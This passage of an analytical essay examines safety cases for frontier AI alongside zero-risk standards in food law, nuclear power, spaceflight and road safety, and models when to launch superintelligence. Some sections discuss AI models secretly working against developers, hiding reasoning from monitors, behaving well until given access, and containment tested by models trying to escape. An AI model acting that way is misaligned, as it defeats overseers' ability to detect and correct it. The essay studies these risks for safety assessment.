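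Feakins and colleagues want the safety argument to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. It would cover choices such as which data to leave out and whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't follow. They object to making a separate safety case for each stage, because a decision at one stage affects the others. One of their examples of bad practice is a template in which the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. An argument would help, but no set of tests could support the claim as worded, because it is a claim of zero risk.

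Their criticism of the documents is convincing, but the comparison with aerospace also shows that AI developers lack a theory of how design decisions affect risk. An engine designer knows fairly well how a change of alloy affects the risk of a broken blade, whereas an AI developer can make a careful decision about training data, and record it properly, without knowing what it will do to the model's behaviour. Starting the safety case earlier produces better records and more chances to notice a problem, but it doesn't provide that theory.

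In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts that companies will produce strong safety cases if extremely capable AI arrives within a few years. A company would need security good enough to keep very capable attackers from stealing the model, and strong evidence that the model isn't scheming. Greenblatt expects neither to be ready in time, even with help from earlier AI systems, and doubts that companies would stop voluntarily if they couldn't make the case. He therefore favours work that reduces risk, even if it doesn't establish that the risk is low.

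He also worries that writing safety cases harms how people think, and would rather companies focused on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development, so his complaint applies to the thin version that AI researchers have adopted. Safety engineers call that version "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision already made. This is a fair answer to the complaint about thinking, but it strengthens the complaint about time, because the fuller version takes longer.

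Events since then count slightly against Greenblatt's prediction about stopping. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards. Such pauses show that a company will sometimes wait for better evidence, but they are much shorter than a new science usually takes to mature.

In a 2025 LessWrong post, Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris raised a more basic objection. Safety engineers mostly deal with systems that are dangerous because they are complicated, but the main dangers from AI come from adversaries, either people who want to misuse a model or a model that works against its developers. He thinks it is unclear whether safety cases are a good guide for such problems. Feakins and colleagues partly support this, noting that safety cases and security cases have usually been separate and citing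 research on the practical difficulties of extending the safety case method to security.

Shlegeris's objection is strong where a safety case relies on failure rates. Failure rates suit parts that fail by chance, such as a worn pump, but an intruder looks for the moment when the backup is out of service. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 random trials, an adversary who finds a situation that defeats both can use it every time. The objection is weaker against the practice of writing down an argument so that other people can attack it, which security needs at least as much as engineering does.

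Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, think that company safety frameworks imply more confidence than anyone can justify. These frameworks typically say which test results would require which safeguards. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, lists the assumptions behind the tests. The testers must have thought of all the important threats, their tasks must be good substitutes for the real danger, and they must have elicited the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that many of these assumptions can't yet be justified. They want regulators to make developers state and justify them, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

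Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, sees more value in imperfect frameworks. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he supports commitments that require specific protections if a model has specific capabilities. Companies can adopt rough versions early and improve them as the field matures. On this view, waiting for settled science would leave companies without rules in the meantime, and people learn to write better rules partly by using flawed ones.

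OpenAI's experience with its long-running model fits Karnofsky's view. Limited use exposed failures that the tests had missed, and the company wrote better tests and concluded that gradual deployment is valuable. But learning this way works only if early failures are small and visible. It doesn't protect against a model that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious damage, the case that worries MIRI. Karnofsky's approach is therefore reasonable for models whose worst plausible failure people could recover from. For models that could do worse, MIRI's demand for justification in advance is hard to avoid, although it may mean that nobody can build them for a long time.

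### Treating a model as dangerous because nobody can rule it out

Companies have applied stricter protections to models without first settling what the models can do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than earlier models. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. OpenAI made a similar decision about biological risks in July 2025, when it released its ChatGPT agent.

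OpenAI later applied the same reasoning at a higher level of danger. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reports preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI cited this evidence and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen its safeguards before it had determined whether Astra met the threshold. It confirmed the Critical classification in September.

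The burden of proof from ordinary safety cases also applies to a model's abilities. Suppose testers are 80% sure that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability but without safeguards would have a 5% chance of contributing to a disaster within a year. Releasing the model without safeguards then carries a risk of 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. If safeguards make a disaster ten times less likely, the risk falls to 0.1% without the company having to find out whether the model has the ability.

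The developer still needs a theory, but a different one, because the argument now depends on whether the safeguards reduce the danger tenfold rather than on whether the testers elicited everything the model can do. The estimate of that reduction comes from tests with their own weaknesses. A company can also take precautions only against dangers it has thought to classify. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on severe harm, meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, which allows some risk to remain.

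### From an aspiration to a procedure

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.) Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

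That reason describes an immature theory well. It means evidence about one model doesn't transfer reliably to the next, whereas an aircraft maker can use decades of evidence about similar wings. OpenAI partly meets the demand of Feakins and colleagues for an argument that begins before deployment, because it starts with training. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out how staff and customers use the finished model. Mowshowitz wasn't sure they would be enough, though he thought carrying them out fully would put developers far ahead of current practice.

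OpenAI gave a broader account by November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes safety cases as a process the company has introduced. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves to use by the public. During training, when the company knows least about whether the model will behave as intended, it depends mostly on containment and monitoring. As the model later gets more access, the argument for safety has to rely more on the model's own good behaviour. OpenAI also says the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on containment alone.

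The order is sensible, because staff gather evidence about the model while its access is still limited. But as exposure grows, the argument depends more on the model's trustworthiness, where the theory is least mature. OpenAI also tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. This is a demanding test for its current models, but it gives weaker evidence that the containment would hold a much stronger successor.

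In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards, partly to complement its safety cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR, which measures AI capabilities, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training. Apollo Research will assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

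- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Two of these four claims in the safety case depend on the last. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record in tests and in use would be much weaker evidence, because nobody would expect to see the attempts. The assessors should therefore put a large share of their effort into detectability. The claim about training is more independent, because they can examine what the training rewarded without reading the model's reasoning. But it needs a theory of how rewards shape behaviour, and the experiment with insecure code shows how surprising the effects can be.

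Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will include the questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, but says the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors will use OpenAI's data and monitoring systems for some of the work. They may well catch mistakes in OpenAI's reasoning, but an error in the shared data could mislead both the assessors and OpenAI.

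### What developers say about the remaining risk

Leading developers don't claim that their systems carry no risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei wrote that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them "very small". He rejects the idea that AI has a fixed chance of causing disaster, like a roll of the dice. The size of the risk depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

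Amodei is right that choices change the risk, however immature the theory is. But it doesn't follow that the choices now available can make the risk very small. A safety case would need evidence of how much the available methods reduce it. He also gives no number for "very small" and doesn't say over what period or for which models it should hold. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. This puts the burden of proof on the doubters, whereas a safety case would put it on the developer.

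Risk ratings for particular models are more specific, but they are often still given in words rather than numbers. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic rated the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, though not with every step of the argument. The rating doesn't claim zero risk, and it may be as precise as the evidence allowed. But readers can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million, so they can't add up the risk over many models or compare it with a limit. Even a wide numerical range would be more useful, along with the assumptions that would change it most.

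Amodei's critics mainly dispute how soon the risk could become very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years of slower development. His group at the AI Futures Project doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI do what people intend, even if AI speeds up the research. For comparison, Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that Anthropic is delaying the first phase of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that careful work will be enough without arguing for it. Mowshowitz does accept that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

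That concession seems right, and it shows where the disagreement lies. For current models, developers can cite experience of how safeguards perform, including how they fail. Nobody has such experience with superintelligence, so a claim that its risk is "very small" has to rest on theory.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

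This would put the burden of proof on the developer at each step, as a safety case does. Of the two measures, perplexity is easy to calculate, but researchers are still working out how to measure whether monitors would catch a model that was hiding something. A developer could therefore know precisely that a model had reached a threshold but have only a rough idea of whether it was safe to go further. OpenAI adds that humans might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became intelligent enough. If so, a safety case for such a system would have to show both that it was trustworthy and that people could still understand and correct what it did.

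## Zero risk as a public promise and a legal standard

Leading AI developers do not claim zero risk, but governments and companies in older fields have promised it or written it into law. The results depend heavily on whether anyone can admit that some danger remains without breaking the law or the promise.

### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 the US Congress required food additives to be safe. The same law's Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from treating an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk or large the benefit. Congress adopted almost the same rule for colour additives in 1960.

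The rule was strict because of doubt about the science. In *Public Citizen v. Young*, Judge Stephen Williams (1987) recounts how Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, defended it in 1960. Flemming said that scientists could judge whether a dye caused tumours in animals, but that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a substance that causes cancer. He promised to ask Congress for more discretion if the science improved. His position was reasonable at the time, because a calculation of tiny risk deserves little trust if the theory behind it is immature, and people could easily do without a particular shade of lipstick.

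Food could still contain carcinogens under the Delaney Clause. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, explains that the legal definition of "food additive" excluded pesticides on raw crops and substances the government had approved before 1958. By the time he wrote, the FDA had used the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food.

Better instruments then made "zero" a stricter standard. Until 1955, chemists usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. Later methods were more than a thousand times as sensitive. In a survey from the early 1980s, FDA researchers found residues of 60 chemicals in 120 kinds of food. The methods of 1955 would probably have missed 39 of those chemicals, which were present at levels below 0.05 parts per million.

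For livestock drugs, the law defined zero by what tests could detect. In 1962, Congress allowed farmers to give animals a carcinogenic drug if approved methods found no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. The U.S. Department of Justice (1995) advised that the FDA could not declare "no residue" once a method had detected some, even if the amount carried no significant risk. A more sensitive test could therefore rule out a drug although neither the drug nor the meat had changed.

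The FDA kept the rule workable partly by narrowing what it covered. When chemists found traces of a carcinogen in the dye Green No. 5, the agency still approved it because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in animals. A court accepted this in 1984.

In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The FDA called this "effectively no risk" and claimed the power to disregard trivial risks. The court in *Public Citizen v. Young* agreed that the risks were trivial, but ruled "with some reluctance" that Congress had left no exception for them. Williams pointed out that the ban on carcinogenic dyes could even make people less safe. A company that can't use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million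 may switch to a dye that is poisonous in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million, because the law allows small risks of other kinds.

New knowledge of how chemicals cause cancer made the rule look even stranger. The FDA (2025) revoked its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 "as a matter of law" because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The dye causes this cancer through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, and the FDA said the available evidence did not support claims of danger to people. Food companies have until January 2027 to change their recipes.

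Flemming planned for Congress to step in when the science improved, and it eventually did for pesticides. A carcinogenic pesticide could be legal on a raw apple but illegal in applesauce, because residues in processed food counted as additives. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to allow the residues where the risk was extremely low, but a federal court rejected this in 1992, according to the Cato Institute's *Good Bye Pesticide*. Food processors, who were about to lose fungicides they relied on, then pressed for a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains that the 1996 Food Quality Protection Act set a single standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" for raw and processed food. Congress left the Delaney Clause in force for other additives.

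The Delaney Clause was a defensible precaution while the theory was immature, but the FDA had no power to relax it as the theory improved. Congress took 38 years to change the rule for pesticides and still hasn't changed it for dyes.

### "Safe" without "risk-free"

In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a different law in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, so it chose the lowest level industry could achieve.

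The Court struck the new limit down. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, said that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk before it could tighten a limit. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour.

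The distinction is sound, but the decision also put the burden of proof on the regulator, the reverse of what a safety case does. Where the burden falls matters most when knowledge is poor. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which isn't far from the risk that Stevens thought might justify action. OSHA had declined to rely on the estimate and gave no figure of its own. The old limit stayed in force for most of a decade while OSHA gathered support for a numerical estimate. In 1987 OSHA set the limit at 1 part per million again, this time estimating that the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers over a working life.

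OSHA mistakenly treated the absence of proof of safety as all the evidence it needed. But an agency can reject zero risk as a standard and still make companies prove that a risk is small, which is roughly what the 1996 pesticide law does.

### Japan's nuclear safety myth

A public promise of zero risk can be harder to revise than a law. For decades Japan's government and power companies assured people near nuclear plants that a severe accident could not happen. The Japanese call this the safety myth, *anzen shinwa*.

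On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded its emergency generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down. The main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had designed its defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions behind the figure and asked an engineering society to study the method, but they did not build a wall in the meantime.

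An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made, foreseeable and preventable. It described how the promise of safety had hindered specific precautions. Regulators had told the companies that they didn't need to consider a long loss of all power because it was so unlikely, and then asked the companies to write the justification for leaving it out. When a government commission began bringing emergency planning up to international standards in 2006, the nuclear regulator worried that the change would make residents anxious. In 2011 the official planning zone still reached only 8 to 10 kilometres from the plant, and the government had to evacuate everyone within 20 kilometres.

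TEPCO's own reform task force said in 2012 that the company had feared new measures against severe accidents would suggest that its existing plants were unsafe. The task force said the company also worried that the measures could encourage lawsuits and opponents of nuclear power, or force it to shut its reactors until the work was finished. The International Atomic Energy Agency's director general concluded in 2015 that the assumption of safety was a major reason Japan was so poorly prepared.

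A company that has said its plant poses no risk has to explain why it is building a higher wall or holding an evacuation drill. If it had said that a small risk remained, it could have presented either one as an improvement.

The myth of absolute safety doesn't explain everything, since walls also cost money. At the Tokai plant, further south, another company had raised a wall around its seawater pumps after the local government published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was nearly finished when the tsunami came, and the wall kept enough pumps running to cool the reactor. So the myth discouraged upgrades without making them impossible. It probably did the most harm where a precaution was expensive and the evidence for it was disputed, as at Fukushima.

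### Conclusions held in advance

A private belief in safety can also shape how people read the evidence. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman examined how NASA judged the shuttle's reliability in an appendix to the official report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

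The record of past rockets did not support the lower figure. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought great care might bring this down to a little under 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that a crewed mission was different because its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

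The shuttle's flight record could not settle the matter either. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight, which by the rule of three is consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 8. A shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of loss would get through 24 flights 79% of the time, so the clean record was only weak evidence for the managers' figure. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million at the managers' failure rate and 39% at the engineers'.

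Managers also read warnings as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets, in one case a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not designed to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the "normalization of deviance".

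The same phrase came up after the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's formal safety case had been finished only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he traced the accident to design changes from the 1960s onwards, which made it possible for fuel to touch pipes at 400 degrees. Leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal.

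The safety case should have found this. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes passages saying that it took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave's explanation was that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they saw their job as documenting what they thought everyone already knew. But 30 years without this kind of fire was weak evidence that an ageing fleet was safe when crews now used it more heavily and refuelled it in the air more often.

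### Confirmation bias and its remedies

Nancy Leveson thinks the Nimrod's problems came partly from the safety case method itself. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, she argued that confirmation bias leads people who set out to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is, and to read doubtful evidence in its favour. She recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does, and design out the hazards they find.

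A regulator learns little from a convincing safety case if the team would probably have produced one whether or not the system was safe. Suppose a regulator thinks that 70% of submitted systems are safe, and that teams that want to approve their systems write convincing safety cases for 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. A convincing case then raises the probability that a system is safe only from 70% to 73%. If a hostile reviewer catches most of the bad arguments, so that only 20% of unsafe systems still get a convincing case, a convincing case raises the probability to 92%.

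This supports Leveson's criticism of one-sided safety cases, but it doesn't show that a written argument is a bad idea, since someone who wants to attack a system also benefits from knowing exactly why its designers think it is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform the method. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that he proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" and keeping them short, easy to understand and written in-house. The new name may remind people to look for risks, but it seems unlikely to change much by itself.

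Independent review should help more, provided the reviewer actually scrutinises the safety case. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not properly checked the work. A reviewer needs enough time and expertise to find a flaw, and must not suffer for reporting one.

Another remedy is to record defeaters and keep each one visible until someone answers it. People are then less likely to forget a doubt, but they can still ignore it. The Nimrod team left about 40% of its listed hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and the aircraft kept flying. A list of doubts therefore needs a rule for which ones must be resolved before the system is used, and someone other than the list's author should decide when a doubt has been resolved.

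Researchers know little about how well safety cases, or independent challenges to them, work. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020) asks how safety cases are supposed to make systems safer, and what kind of study could show whether they do. Until such studies exist, the argument for independent challenge rests mostly on accidents like the Nimrod's and on what psychologists know about bias.

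### Why people prefer zero

The public also tends to reward promises of zero. In 1993 Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther published a survey about cleaning up two hazardous waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Respondents ranked three plans. Two would each prevent six cases a year, and the third would prevent five, including all four at the second site. 42% of respondents ranked the third plan above at least one of the others. Preferring to eliminate one risk entirely over a larger total reduction in risk is called zero-risk bias.

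People can prefer an option that eliminates a risk even when the total risk is identical. In a study by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, people considered a vaccine that would reduce their chance of a disease from 20% to 10%. When the vaccine was described as working half the time, 40% said they would take it. When it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally common strains, 57% said they would. The second description includes a zero only because it splits the risk between two strains.

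This preference may be partly reasonable. If a site causes no cancer, the government can stop monitoring it and the neighbours can stop worrying. The survey question didn't mention these benefits, though respondents may have assumed them. But these benefits don't explain the vaccine result, because a person who takes the vaccine still has a 10% chance of getting the same disease. The Delaney Clause offered similar comfort by removing one category of carcinogen from food while leaving the others.

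### Zero as a target

Sweden's road-safety policy is the best argument for keeping zero in some form. In 1997 its parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. The policy assumes that drivers will always make mistakes and makes the designers of roads and vehicles responsible for preventing those mistakes from killing anyone. Planners start from what a human body can survive. Where cars and pedestrians mix, for example, speeds should not exceed 30 kilometres an hour. Sweden put cable barriers between opposing lanes on many rural roads, and deaths there fell by roughly three-quarters.

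Road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to 229 in 2023. Other rich countries also made their roads safer over this period, so the policy can't account for the whole decline. Sweden also badly missed its first interim goal of halving deaths by 2007. But because nobody had claimed that the roads were already safe, officials could admit the failure and set a new goal.

A claim of zero risk describes the system as it is now, so each accident or proposed improvement embarrasses the people who made the claim. Managers who set zero as a target acknowledge that the system still kills people, and they have a reason to look for the next improvement. Feynman's question to NASA was about this distinction. Its officials had used the success rate that a crewed mission ought to have as an estimate of the rate it did have.

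Economists have objected that a target of zero is irrational because nobody can reach it, and because the last few deaths may cost more to prevent than people would pay. In 2007 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and two colleagues replied that an unreachable goal can still be rational if it guides and motivates people and they can tell whether they are getting closer. This answers the objection about reachability, but not the one about cost. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road-safety researcher, warned in 1999 that a country which spent without limit on preventing road deaths could end up with more deaths overall, because it would have less money for other things that keep people alive. Officials who adopt a target of zero therefore still need some other way to decide how much to spend on each step towards it.

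A target of zero can also turn back into a claim of zero if a company rewards managers for reporting no injuries, because some of them will stop reporting injuries. In a 2017 study of large British building firms, Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty found that workers on sites with "zero accident" policies were, if anything, slightly more likely to suffer a fatal or major accident. The numbers were small, and the companies with such policies may have done more dangerous work. Sweden's target is less prone to underreporting because road deaths are hard to hide and the people who count them don't lose a bonus when the number goes up.

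## Acceptable residual risk and the choice between proceeding and waiting

Some risk always remains, so somebody has to decide how much to accept. Britain has unusually explicit rules about this for industrial hazards. Those rules give much less guidance on harms that could end humanity, where the choice may be between proceeding now and waiting until people understand the danger better.

### The British limits

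British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a test from a 1949 court case about a coal miner's death, an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death a year. A blast wall would halve that risk, which over 30 years would prevent 0.3 deaths on average. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the wall is worth £600,000. A wall that cost £1 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company would probably have to build it, because £1 million isn't grossly more than £600,000. If the wall cost £20 million, the company could refuse, though the law sets no exact multiple at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

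*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, combines the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test with guidelines on an individual's yearly risk of death.

| Yearly risk of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual cases |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is ALARP |
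| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, so HSE usually asks for nothing more unless a reasonable measure is available |

The guidelines began with Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Layfield asked HSE to publish tolerable levels of risk and wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

The upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE mostly expects companies to follow established good practice, and it accepts that none may exist for a new or poorly studied hazard. HSE also asks companies to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. That is sensible for a factory, but when the theory is immature, unforeseen causes may account for most of the risk.

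### When everyone could die

A limit on each person's risk doesn't depend on how many people would die at once. Suppose a technology had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 8.2 billion people. Each person's risk would be at HSE's limit for the public, but the expected toll would be 820,000 deaths a year, and the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1%.

HSE has a stricter rule for accidents with many deaths. It considers an industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. For exactly 50 deaths, that is 0.01 expected deaths a year. A regulator who allowed the same number of expected deaths from human extinction would set the limit at about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE based its rule on the risks around one group of installations, at Canvey Island on the Thames, and warns that it may not suit very different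 hazards, so the extinction figure isn't a real limit. But the two ways of extending HSE's rules give answers that differ by a factor of about 80 million, so the rules can't settle the question.

A count of expected deaths also leaves out everyone who would have lived later. HSE says there are no generally agreed weights for irreversible harm to future generations.

Consent is another difficulty. A worker accepts some risk in return for pay and can look for another job, whereas the limit for the public covers risks that other people impose. Nobody can opt out of a risk to all of humanity, and people who haven't been born can't agree to one. ALARP also relies on companies reviewing their precautions as they learn from experience, which they couldn't do after human extinction.

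HSE does allow for refusing such risks altogether. It believes society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". If Layfield was right that public opinion should underlie these judgements, a company that wants to build something that could kill everyone shouldn't set the limit on acceptable risk by itself.

### Expected value, risk aversion and precaution

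One way to set a limit is to compare expected outcomes. In Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. If it kills everyone with probability x, launching it raises life expectancy when

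(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the same calculation gives a limit of 33%.

Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. They don't mean anyone should accept a 90% risk if ten years of research could reduce it to 5%.

Many people are also averse to risk. Few would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, even with a small bonus for winning. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year of life worth somewhat less than the one before. With the degree of risk aversion he takes from studies of health choices, the 97% limit falls only to about 93%, because the potential gain of 1,400 years is so large. Doubt about that gain is a much better reason for caution than moderate risk aversion.

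A precautionary rule puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of such gains. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in the 2000s that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. If a regulator bans a new drug because it might kill people, patients may die of the disease it would have treated. Similarly, a rule against any action that could lead to extinction forbids launching superintelligence, but also waiting, since a nuclear war or an engineered disease could come first. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice the dangers of one option and overlook those of the others.

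Sunstein's objection defeats any rule that reacts to the mere possibility of disaster, but not one that compares how likely disaster is under each option. He also supported special precautions against catastrophes. If launching now carries a 10% risk and waiting a year carries 0.1%, a cautious person would wait. The choice becomes harder as research makes launching safer and the risk from each year of waiting adds up.

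### Risk per year and risk per step

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk, such as that of an asteroid impact, grows with the time people spend in a dangerous situation. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and taking longer to move doesn't automatically raise or lower the risk.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how to balance the two. Suppose launching a new system today has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and each year of research cuts the remaining risk by about a fifth (18%, to be exact). Waiting carries a 0.1% risk of extinction a year from other causes, which a successful launch would end. After t years, the risk of launching is p = 0.10 × e^(−0.2t), and the total risk is

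1 − e^(−0.001t) × (1 − p).

| Years of waiting | Risk while waiting | Risk of launching | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 15 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.02% | 3.0% |

The total risk is lowest after about 15 years of waiting. By then the risk of launching is about 0.5%, and another year of research would remove only about 0.1 percentage points, which is as much risk as another year of waiting adds. Launching five years earlier or later makes little difference, so the exact date isn't needed. Launching immediately is about five times as dangerous as waiting 15 years.

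The best launch date depends heavily on how fast research reduces the risk of launching. If research cut that risk by only 2% a year, the best wait would be about 37 years and the total risk about 8%. If research stopped after five years, with the launch risk at 3.7%, further waiting would only add danger, but waiting would still be justified if research kept cutting the remaining risk by 3% a year. If research never made progress, launching would be as dangerous as about 105 years of waiting, so somebody who cared only about the next century would prefer never to launch.

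Rivals can greatly shorten the best wait. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival launches first without using any of the safety research, so its system still carries a 10% risk. The best wait then falls to about 7 years, and the total risk rises to 5.3%. If the chance is 20% a year, the best wait is about 3 years and the total risk is 7.7%.

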